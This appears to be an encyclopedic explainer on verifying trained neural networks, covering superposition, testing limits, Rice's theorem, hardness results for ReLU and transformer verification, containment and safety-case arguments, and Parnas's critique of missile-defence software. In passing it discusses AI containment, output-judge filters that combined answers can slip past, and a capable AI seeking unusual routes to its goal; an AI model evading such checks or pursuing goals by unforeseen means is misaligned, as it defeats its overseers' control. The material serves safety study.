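# Verifying a learned AI system before it runs, and the alternative of teaching it gradually

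## What it means to verify a learned system before it runs

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. The larger networks have many billions of them. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many rounds until the program's outputs fit the training examples. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on networks of this kind, as do the newer AI agents that write software or search the web with little supervision.

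An engineer can check an ordinary program by reading its instructions. A neural network instead runs on numbers that nobody wrote, and an engineer can learn almost nothing by reading them. Researchers therefore disagree about whether anyone can verify such a system, that is, show in advance that it will behave as it should. Some of the doubters favour the older idea of teaching an artificial mind gradually and correcting it along the way. Both the dispute and the proposal depend on what "verify" and "before it runs" can mean for a trained program.

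### How training sets the weights

A network consists of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. With this function, a unit with inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b produces max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

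Training usually starts from random weights. In the case of a language model, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. A formula turns the probability of the word that actually came next into an error score, L. Calculus gives, for each weight w, the direction in which a small change would lower the error, and the procedure replaces w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size. Then it moves on to the next stretch of text. The designers choose the layout of the units, the examples and the error formula, and they have no further say in any single weight. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put it, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. ("Model" is the usual word for a trained network.)

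A learned system can solve a task in a way its developers did not expect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that researchers trained on addition that wraps round, as the hours do on a clock face. The network did not add and carry as a person would, but used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. The researchers worked this out only afterwards.

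The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main phases in training large models. The first, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns a broad base of information. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and is rewarded or penalised according to a score. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

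The model is only one part of the product. Developers also add web access, filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, and software that lets the model plan and use tools. A claim to have verified "the AI" may refer to the model alone or to the whole product, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Three concepts in two units

Checking a network would be easier if every unit stood for one concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that some units do, but that this seems to be rare in large language models. Networks mostly use a distributed representation, in which each concept is stored across many units and each unit also helps represent other concepts.

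*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a network has two units to record three colours, and it gives each colour a direction, which is a pair of values for the two units. These are the values before any step that removes negative numbers.

| Colour present | First unit | Second unit |
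|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first unit rises with red and falls with green or blue, so no single label fits it. If it reads −0.5, an observer who watches only that unit cannot tell green from blue.

The two readings together still contain the information. Multiplying each reading by red's corresponding value and adding the products measures how much red is present. For pure green, this gives (−0.5 × 1) + (0.87 × 0) = −0.5 for red. The same calculation gives 1 for green and −0.5 for blue. Setting the negative results to zero leaves only green, at full strength.

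The readings can be ambiguous when all three colours occur together. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount of red, green and blue to a mixture leaves both units unchanged. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, and a salmon pink, with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, both produce the readings (1/3, 0). If at most two colours are ever present, each pair of readings has one possible source. The arrangement therefore works when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, as in language, where most concepts are absent from most sentences.

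Real networks have thousands of units per layer, so the same arrangement could let them represent far more concepts than they have units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes a unit that may respond to city names, date formats, fragments of programming languages and proper names. It explains that the units come from the designers' layout while the directions come from training, and nothing forces the two to align. The toy example doesn't establish that large language models actually represent more concepts than they have units, and Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. They cite work in which units responded to several concepts even though the network had enough units for all of them. Inspecting a network unit by unit is equally difficult under either explanation.

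### Two meanings of "decentralised"

People call a system decentralised when no single part controls it, but the word covers two arrangements with opposite consequences for checking. In the first, the system consists of modules with agreed interfaces. A payroll program might have one module that calculates tax and another that prints payslips, with a written agreement on what the tax module accepts and returns. An inspector can check the tax module against that agreement without opening the printing module, then check that the printing module relies only on what the agreement specifies. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of modules, and a team can divide it.

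A trained network is decentralised in a different way. Its knowledge is spread across the weights, and no agreement defines what one part must do for another. Its designers do give it parts. Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. But Sharkey and colleagues, reviewing attempts to break networks down into such parts, conclude that neurons, attention heads and layers are all poor units for dividing up a network. Single heads, like single neurons, serve several purposes, and some representations seem to span multiple layers.

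A transformer is hard to check one part at a time, partly because all its components read from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their results to it. At any layer, the stream is the sum of the encoded input and the outputs of all earlier components. A later component can depend on any of those outputs, and training strengthens that dependence wherever it lowers the error. Researchers do find circuits, sets of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation, but they have to discover the boundaries after training. So the fact that engineers can easily check modular systems is not evidence that they can check a network the same way.

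### Understanding, specification, verification and testing

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Under this definition, a partial account may count as understanding if it is enough to fix a particular fault. The most demanding standard is a mechanistic account of everything the network does. Having all the weights is not understanding in this sense, just as a player can know every rule of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

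A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For example, "The controller never commands a speed above 30 kilometres an hour" is a specification. "The assistant is honest" becomes one only once someone has defined which outputs count as dishonest in which circumstances.

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification on every input in a stated range. In symbols, if f is the network, X the range of inputs and φ the specification, the verifier must show that φ(x, f(x)) holds for all x in X. In the colour example, let r, g and b be the amounts of red, green and blue, each between 0 and 1. The first unit outputs r − 0.5g − 0.5b. Suppose the specification requires this output to stay between −1 and 1. The largest possible value is 1, from full red with no green or blue, and the smallest is −1, from full green and blue with no red, so the unit meets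 the specification. This proof covers infinitely many mixtures without requiring anyone to know what the unit is for, but it establishes only the property that someone thought to specify.

Testing means running the system on some inputs and checking the results. If the tester draws the inputs at random from the situations the system will face, the results support a statistical estimate of how often it fails. After n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For three thousand trials, that limit is about one in a thousand, which still allows up to a thousand failures in a million uses. The estimate no longer holds if the system starts to face different kinds of inputs, and it doesn't apply when an adversary searches for an input that makes the system fail.

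Even in simple models, there can be a large gap between what holds for almost all inputs and what can be guaranteed for all of them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a network layer with d units that stores n concepts, each either present or absent, and asked how many can be present before it is no longer possible to recover which ones they are. When the concepts occur at random and their directions are suitably spread out, recovery succeeds with high probability for up to on the order of d/log n concepts. With directions spaced as evenly as possible, recovery is guaranteed for every combination only up to the order of √d. For 10,000 units and a million concepts, these limits are roughly 700 and 100, ignoring constant factors. A tester who sampled combinations of 400 concepts could therefore see only successes even if some combinations would fail.

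A record of good behaviour, in which the system has run for some time and nobody has reported harm, is weaker evidence still. Nobody chose the inputs to test the system, and the record omits failures that users did not notice. For many everyday products, though, it is most of the evidence a buyer has.

Barez and colleagues point out that both kinds of observation, as tests of behaviour, can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Testers who see a model carry out one working cyberattack know that it can attack computers, but if a thousand attempts fail, they may only have asked in the wrong way. A model can also get good results through the wrong mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, which works for photographs of caught fish but can fail when the fish is in water.

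### The steps between training and release

A modern model runs long before its release, so "before it runs" does not refer to a single moment when somebody switches the system on. In pretraining the model does little beyond predicting text, but in reinforcement learning it may already write and execute code or operate tools, because this kind of training works by scoring the model's actions. An action with bad effects can therefore happen during training, before anyone examines the finished model.

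Developers have begun to treat training itself as needing a safety argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that no reinforcement learning run on the company's most advanced kind of model should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI's ideal is a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company conceded that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

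After training, or during pauses in it, a developer tests the system internally, then lets its own staff use it, then releases it, first to selected customers and later generally. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts any release to certain users or application to certain real tasks as deployment, and notes that deployment comes in many types and degrees. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the sequence into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each advance. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. Since an incident in July 2026 at the AI company Hugging Face, it no longer trusts sandboxes alone to contain its strongest models. As access widens, safety depends more on the model's own dispositions.

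Each step can reveal faults that the previous one missed. When OpenAI staff began limited use of a model built for long tasks, they found new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It could pause access because it still controlled the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them for download.

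Developers keep adjusting models after general release. A test result or proof applies to one set of weights, and it may no longer hold after further training.

### The question in its exact form

Whether a neural network can be verified depends on which property is being checked, over which inputs, at which step, and with what confidence. It takes only a few lines to prove, before anyone uses the network in the colour example, that its first unit stays between −1 and 1 on every permitted mixture. Proving before a language model's first reinforcement learning run that it will never help anybody build a weapon, in any conversation, is much harder, and the first difficulty is defining "help". Most practical demands fall somewhere between these two, and people who seem to contradict each other often have different properties, inputs, steps or levels of confidence in mind.

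The debate includes four main views. The first is that no general method can verify such systems. Its supporters often cite Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation about what no procedure can decide for all programs. The second is that large networks are too complex for people to understand fully, whatever method they use. The third is that people can build AI that can be verified if they design it for proof from the start. The fourth is that developers should teach a machine gradually, like a child, and give it more freedom as it shows that it can be trusted.

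## The view that no general method can verify such a system

Supporters of this view rely on the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can and cannot work out. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, uses it to argue that nobody can completely control a highly advanced AI, which would mean predicting all its actions and ensuring that it meets its safety requirements in every situation. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, also concludes that powerful AI systems cannot be contained.

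The mathematical case rests on two kinds of theorems. Some show that no procedure can answer certain questions about all programs, however long it runs. Others show that a procedure exists but may need more time or memory than anyone will ever have. The second kind matters more for real neural networks, because they are finite.

### The halting argument

A program halts if it eventually stops. Some programs never do, and running a program is not a reliable way to find out whether it will halt, because one that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input.

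If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D takes the text of any program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text as input. D then runs for ever if H's answer is yes and halts if it is no. When D is given its own text, H's answer is about D itself. A yes makes D run for ever and a no makes it halt, so the answer is wrong in both cases and H cannot exist.

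Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extended the result to harm. Suppose a checker could decide, for any program and input, whether running the program will ever harm people. Take any program M and any input w, and build a new program that does two things in order:

1. It simulates M on w, as a pure calculation with no effect on the outside world.
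2. It carries out a harmful action.

The new program reaches the second step only if M halts on w. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether M halts on w. Since M and w could be anything, the checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable, so no such checker exists. The same argument applies to any other forbidden action, such as sending an email.

Henry Rice published the general form in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. In symbols, let φₓ be the function that program x computes, and let P be a set containing some but not all such functions. Then no algorithm decides, for every x, whether φₓ belongs to P.

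The proof uses the same construction. Choose a program q that has the property, and assume that a program that never halts lacks it. (If it has the property, choose a q that lacks it instead, and the same argument works.) Build a program that, on any input y, first simulates M on w and then runs q on y. If M halts, the new program behaves like q and has the property. If M doesn't halt, the new program never halts and lacks the property. The theorem does not cover features of the program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check by reading.

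### A checker that may answer "don't know"

These theorems are about arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy, who supports the conclusion, notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues works only for arbitrary programs. A developer needs a verdict only on the program it wants to release, not on every possible program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that Turing's result allows for an algorithm that answers correctly for some programs.

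Such a checker could output "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and always be right when it gives a definite answer. A developer who released only the programs marked "safe" would discard some safe ones but never release an unsafe one. Programmers already accept this trade when they use languages whose compilers reject some programs that would have run without error. Undecidability would then limit which useful systems the developer could release, but would not make the released systems unsafe. The approach could still be impractical if the checker output "don't know" for every useful AI system, and Rice's theorem does not establish whether it would.

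### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AGI, an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. The paper assumes that an AGI can carry out any computation and that its inputs have no limit. Under these assumptions, the result for a fixed system is Rice's theorem with "safe" as the property.

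Gumbau Mezquita also considers finite machines, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every specification, whether all possible finite machines satisfy it. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one finite machine, but argues that checking only the machine a developer ships may not be enough, because a system able to rewrite itself may turn into a machine that nobody has checked.

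The paper therefore treats self-modification separately. It represents an update as a rule Φ that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x), and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status. The theorem has three main conditions: a program that never answers must count as unsafe, its successor must also be unsafe, and at least one safe program must have an unsafe successor. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of keeping the same safety status.

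Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that even if the present system is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether its next version will be. The paper's own example shows that this does not follow. In the example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the update keeps the program's answer to the input 0 but deletes all the others. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present program is safe also knows that the update will make it unsafe. The only undecidable question is whether the present program is safe.

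The conclusion does hold for some other updates. Suppose the new version first searches for an input on which the old program outputs zero, and answers as before once it has found one. If the old program answers every input, the new version does too only if such an input exists, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether one does. So the difficulty depends on which changes a system may make to itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a small, fixed set of permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. Developers can also stop the system after each change and check the new version before it resumes.

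### Finite systems and brute force

Turing's proof concerns an idealised computer with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that an ordinary neural network always halts, because it has a finite number of layers and each does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, verification is decidable, because a checker can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and inspect every output.

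The guarantee may not hold when a program calls the network repeatedly. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it might never produce the token that marks the end. An agent may also keep calling the model indefinitely. Melo and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding a counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps.

Checking every possible input to a language model is infeasible. If a model has 100,000 possible tokens and accepts a text of 1,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible texts. For a text of 200,000 tokens, the number rises to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ texts per second for 10¹⁸ seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, would check only 10³⁶ of them. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ steps as a practical limit. At one step per text, that is enough to check every text of four tokens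 but not every text of five.

Some methods are better than brute force, however. In the colour example, a few lines of arithmetic covered infinitely many mixtures. The theorems about how much computation verification requires address whether a comparable shortcut could work for every network.

### Why small networks can already be hard to check

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work of solving it grows as the problem gets larger. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, even if finding the proof is slow. For example, filling in a large sudoku grid can be hard, but checking a completed one is easy. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, though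 most researchers expect that none does.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking simple properties of neural networks that use the ReLU function, max(0, z), is NP-complete. The checker receives a network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, such as "each input lies between 0 and 1 and the output is above 5", and must decide whether any input satisfies them all. If the conditions describe a fault, a "yes" means the network can fail. The problem is in NP because anyone can confirm a fault by running the network on the input that causes it.

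To show that the problem is among the hardest in NP, Katz and colleagues translated a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions on variables that are each true or false. Each condition joins three of them with "or", as in "a or b or not c", and the solver must decide whether some setting satisfies every condition at once. The translation can go as follows:

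1. Give the network one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. For "a or b or not c", compute 1 − max(0, c − a − b). This equals 0 when a and b are false and c is true, the only setting that breaks the condition. It equals 1 for the other seven settings.
3. Do the same for every condition and add the results. With n conditions, the total reaches n only if all of them hold.
4. Rule out inputs between 0 and 1, such as a half. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal 0 for each input x, which happens only at 0 and at 1.

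The network can therefore produce a total of n from inputs that are all 0 or 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast checker for all such networks would also solve all 3-SAT puzzles quickly. The network stays small even for a puzzle with 300 variables, which has about 10⁹⁰ possible settings. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* uses the translation to generate 96 test problems for verification software.

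A developer usually wants to prove the opposite, that no faulty input exists. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several questions of this kind, about how far a small change in the input can move the output, are co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a proof that is quick to check. Here, one bad input is enough to prove that a network is faulty. As far as anyone knows, not every fault-free network has an equally short proof that no such input exists.

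Verification is hard because the ReLU function has a bend. Without the bend, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), the problem would reduce to linear programming, for which fast methods exist. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that checking even narrow ReLU networks is at least as hard as 3-SAT. The proof packs all the 3-SAT variables into the digits of a single input number.

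All these results describe the worst case. They imply that any method will probably be slow on some networks, without showing which ones. 3-SAT is also hard in the worst case, yet software routinely solves industrial problems with very large numbers of variables. Verifiers work on some real networks, and advocates of designing AI systems to be verifiable build on that success.

### Transformers and texts of any length

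*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives a stronger result for transformers. It studies a simplified kind in which each attention head copies information from exactly one position in the text, whereas the heads in ordinary language models blend information from many positions. The simplified transformer reads a text and either accepts or rejects it. The paper asks how hard it is to decide whether such a transformer accepts any text at all, and whether two of them accept the same texts. If accepting a text stands for some forbidden behaviour, the first question is whether the system can ever behave that way, which is about as simple as a safety question can be. A developer might ask the second question after an update that should not have changed the system's behaviour.

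Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that both problems are EXPSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. Mathematicians have proved that no fast method can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem in every case, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only widely believed.

The proof encodes a tiling puzzle, in which the solver must cover a grid with tiles from a given set so that touching edges match. The grid has 2ᴺ columns and as many rows as the solver likes. A text can describe a proposed solution row by row, with a binary number before each tile to mark its column. For N = 4, the numbers run from 0000 to 1111. To check a tile, the transformer finds the most recent tile with the same column number, which is its neighbour in the previous row, and compares the edges. It accepts the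 text only if everything fits. The transformer needs only enough parts to handle N-digit numbers, although the grid is 2ᴺ columns wide.

As a result, some small transformers accept only extremely long texts. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe a family of them, numbered by n, whose size grows only moderately with n while the shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 10, that length is a number with 309 digits. A tester who tried every shorter text would see only rejections.

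No product accepts a text of that length. If the transformer can read at most 1,000 tokens, an accepted text is a short proof that can be checked by running the model, so the problem is in NP. The theorem also doesn't cover the blended attention of ordinary models. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the corresponding question about fixed-precision versions of those models to future work. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot keep such large counters and may be easier to verify.

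### From hard problems to impossible alignment

Some writers draw much broader conclusions from results like these. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims to prove in five separate ways that safe, highly capable AI is impossible, and one of the five concerns verification. Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system that behaves safely whenever the formula is true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ settings of the variables, and deciding that is co-NP-complete. This part of the argument is sound, and it resembles the translation from 3-SAT.

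Yao then extends the result to systems that may fail occasionally. The proof works only if the tolerated failure rate is below 2⁻ᵐ, which is less than one bad input among all the possible inputs. This threshold shrinks as the system grows, from slightly below one in a billion with 30 variables to below one in 10³⁰ with 100. A tolerance of one failure in a billion is therefore far too high for the proof to apply to a large system, although Yao argues that it is low enough for any sufficiently complex one. Random testing could give useful evidence at that tolerance, though by the 3/n formula it would take about three billion trials on realistic inputs without a failure.

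Another of Yao's theorems states that safe systems have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so training would almost never find one. The proof defines a safety margin that changes smoothly with the weights and counts a network as safe if its margin is at least some fixed amount. But if a network's margin is above that amount, all networks with nearly the same weights are also safe, and together they fill a region with positive volume. Yao's own experiment is also hard to reconcile with the theorem, since 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems (0.372 per cent) met the safety threshold.

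Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases are rare. A capable AI searches for unusual ways to reach its goal, and attackers search for unusual inputs, so a failure that random testing would almost never find may still happen. This is a good reason to demand a guarantee that covers every input, and some networks, such as the colour unit, have one. Yao's argument doesn't show that such a guarantee is impossible, because it concerns the worst case among inputs to one network, whereas the hardness theorems concern the worst case among networks.

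In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann argues more cautiously that even if people agree on exactly how an AI should behave, nobody can certify in general that it will behave that way in open-ended use. He offers no new proof of this and relies on earlier ones, including those of Katz, Bergsträßer and Yao. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results, so restricted systems and narrow properties might still be verifiable.

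Much of the argument depends on the phrase "open-ended use". A limit on the length of the text gives the model a definite range of inputs, but there is no such limit on the situations in which people use its answers. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind. The help is harmless until a new pathogen appears that depends on a similar bond, which makes the same knowledge dangerous. No check of the weights could have revealed this in advance, because the relevant fact was not in the network. The obstacle here is specifying what to check for, and it would remain even if checking took no time or computation.

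Großmann also argues that near-perfect behaviour may not be enough at scale. For example, Yao calculates that an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail about every 11.6 days. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what a failure does, so it would be excellent for a spelling checker but catastrophic for a system that can release a pathogen.

### Building a system from parts with known guarantees

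Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should start from a finite set of components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, rather than build an arbitrary AI and then try to prove it safe. Every such combination has the property, and infinitely many are possible. For example, if every layer in a stack halts, the whole stack halts.

They also propose a filter for any model that is certain to halt. A judge program checks each output before release. If it rejects the output, the system substitutes a default that the judge is known to accept, such as a refusal. Every released output therefore passes the judge's check, whatever the network has learned. Their simplest example is a classifier that should report the probability that a picture shows a cat. After training alone, it might still output 1.3, but a final step that forces every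 result into the range from 0 to 1 prevents this.

This answers the claim that undecidability makes guarantees about AI impossible. Its usefulness for a language model depends on the property being verified. If every part of a system halts, so does the whole, but nobody has shown that the same is true of honesty, and a trained network has no separate honest components to start from. The filter needs a judge that correctly recognises harm, and Melo and colleagues agree that defining such a judge is the main difficulty. A judge that looks at one answer at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several. Großmann cites work in which individually safe answers revealed harmful information when combined.

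### What remains of the view

The central claim is correct that no procedure can give a correct yes or no for every program, and probably none can do so quickly for every neural network. Anyone who offers a universal safety checker for AI is mistaken or is leaving out a condition. But a developer can avoid each of these theorems by giving something up, for example by limiting the length of the input, restricting how the system may change, or accepting "don't know" as an answer. Despite the paper's title, Haider recommends approximate checks with a small error rate as a realistic way to manage risk.

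The theorems do not establish whether the networks that companies train are among the hard cases. In the hardness proofs, mathematicians chose the weights by hand to encode a puzzle. Ordinary training does not aim to do this, and Bergsträßer and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether it can produce their very compact transformers. Someone could also create a hard case on purpose. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Ball and colleagues, who construct language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. For a model that nobody has sabotaged, the difficulty of verification depends on what training has put into the weights, which cannot be determined from computability theory.

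## The view that complexity itself puts full understanding out of reach

Other doubters argue that a large system has so many parts, interacting in so many ways, that nobody can follow what the whole will do. This argument does not depend on a theorem about all programs, and it is older than today's neural networks. Its best-known version concerned proposed hand-written software for defending against nuclear missiles.

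### Parnas on missile-defence software

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Under the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), computers would control a network of sensors and weapons to detect Soviet missiles and shoot them down. David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft software, resigned in June 1985 from a government panel on the programme's computing problems. The eight essays he submitted with his resignation, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), explain why he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy.

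Parnas began by explaining why engineers can rely on older kinds of product. Continuous functions describe most of them, so a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. If a shelf holds 10 kilograms and 20 kilograms, nobody needs to test it with 15. A digital system can jump from one behaviour to another when a single bit changes, so success on two inputs gives no such assurance about a third. Computer hardware is digital too, but its designers build it from many copies of small circuits, and they can test one circuit in every state. Programmers seldom have a reason to build software from many copies of the same part, and a program with only 100 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, which is too many to test.

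Parnas advocated dividing programs into modules. In 1977 two US Navy laboratories asked him to demonstrate the method by building a second version of a working Navy program. They expected this to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. The project convinced him that good methods reduce errors without eliminating them. Each module may be simple enough to analyse completely, but people cannot keep in mind all the conditions that arise when many modules interact. An unlucky sequence of events in the computers stopped one space shuttle launch despite extensive testing.

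Parnas argued that software becomes good enough to use because programmers expect to get it wrong at first and then correct it. They test a program, release it when new errors turn up slowly enough, and keep correcting it afterwards. The US Navy sometimes flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to make these corrections. A missile-defence system could not be corrected this way. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, its programmers would not know what weapons and decoys the enemy would use, and the war would be over before anyone could repair a fault. Parnas concluded that even if the system happened to work, nobody could justifiably believe beforehand that it would.

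He expected little help from mathematical proof. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did neatly defined mathematical tasks, and SDI had no specification to prove anything against. The 500-line figure reflected the state of the art in 1985, not a permanent limit, but better tools would not have supplied the missing specification.

### The replies of the time

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the critics claimed too much. In an unfinished draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. He argued that engineers could test the software in simulated battles more demanding than any they expected and use computers to check proofs about parts of it, and that the defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack. In a later draft, *Statement on SDI*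 (1985), he accepted that the difficulties were real but complained that the critics "jump to the conclusion that they are insuperable". McCarthy proposed a survey of how many failures, delays and cost overruns in earlier large systems had come from software. He had not carried it out, and his impression that hardware caused most of them came from reading newspapers.

His best example was the program that AT&T introduced when the American telephone network changed to electronic switching. He wrote that it had about 10 million instructions and worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. But designers and maintainers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories told Congress in a letter that new equipment rarely performs reliably when it first joins the telephone network, despite rigorous testing. Adams quotes the letter in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense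 Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 thesis. A telephone company can tolerate such failures because a lost call does little harm and engineers can correct the equipment in service. Adams also cites a 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which found no way to ensure that missile-defence software would not fail catastrophically when first used.

McCarthy was right that no principle of computer science rules out reliable software of this size, but Parnas had not claimed otherwise. According to Adams, Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that people can build reliable software when they know all its requirements and can predict its behaviour, as they can for a telephone system. He objected to SDI because it did not meet these conditions.

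Parnas's former colleagues on the panel agreed with much of his assessment. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) describes the limits on software complexity and reliability as relatively inflexible, and concedes that any program large enough for the task will contain errors. The panel proposed changing the system that the software had to control. Designers should divide the sensors and weapons into battle groups that could act alone, instead of coordinating them all centrally. Testers could then check each group separately and infer how the whole would perform.

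Weapons that do not coordinate will sometimes fire at the same missile and leave another untargeted. In the panel's preliminary simulations of the first minutes of an attack, independent weapons needed only about 20 per cent more shots to destroy the same number of targets. The panel preferred firing the extra shots to relying on software that nobody could test.

Test results for individual battle groups can be used to predict how the whole system will perform only if the groups fail independently. The panel compared this inference with the way planners assess nuclear missiles. If one missile type hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about four-fifths of such missiles to do so in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. Suppose each of ten battle groups has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten groups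 will fail together only one time in ten billion. But if all ten run the same program and the fault is in that program, they may all fail together one time in ten. The panel therefore saw an advantage in using software from different suppliers. It also admitted that the groups would still need some coordination, for example to prevent too many warheads from converging on one area, and that this would be difficult to test directly.

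The United States never built the full system, so events did not settle the dispute. Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, later argued that Parnas had blamed software for people's choices. Software never wears out, and it always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions. In Halpern's view, it contains errors because customers will not pay to have them removed. Halpern guessed that a thoroughly debugged copy of Microsoft Word would cost about $2,000 instead of $200. Spending more would certainly remove many errors, but testers can rely on software's consistency only for inputs that someone has already tried, and Parnas was concerned about the vast number that nobody had tried.

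### Which of these premises apply to a trained network

The number of states is at least as much of a problem for a neural network, since there are far more possible texts of even 1,000 tokens than any computer could check. A network's layout is highly repetitive, with the same kind of arithmetic in every unit and nearly the same design in every layer. This helps with proofs about the layout, such as the proof that an ordinary network always halts. But the weights, which determine what the network has learned, differ from unit to unit. Testing one unit therefore reveals almost nothing about its neighbour, whereas the cells of a memory chip are copies that behave alike.

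Continuity is weaker protection than Parnas suggested. A network of ReLU units is a continuous function, so his point about sudden jumps seems not to apply to it, but a continuous function can be extremely steep. If each of 20 layers can double the difference between two inputs, the whole network can magnify it by 2²⁰, or about a million. Two pictures that look identical to a person may then receive different labels. Language models also have jumps. Their inputs are words, and adding "not" to an instruction is not a small change in any useful sense. When a model outputs the most likely next word, a tiny shift between two nearly equal probabilities can change that word and everything after it.

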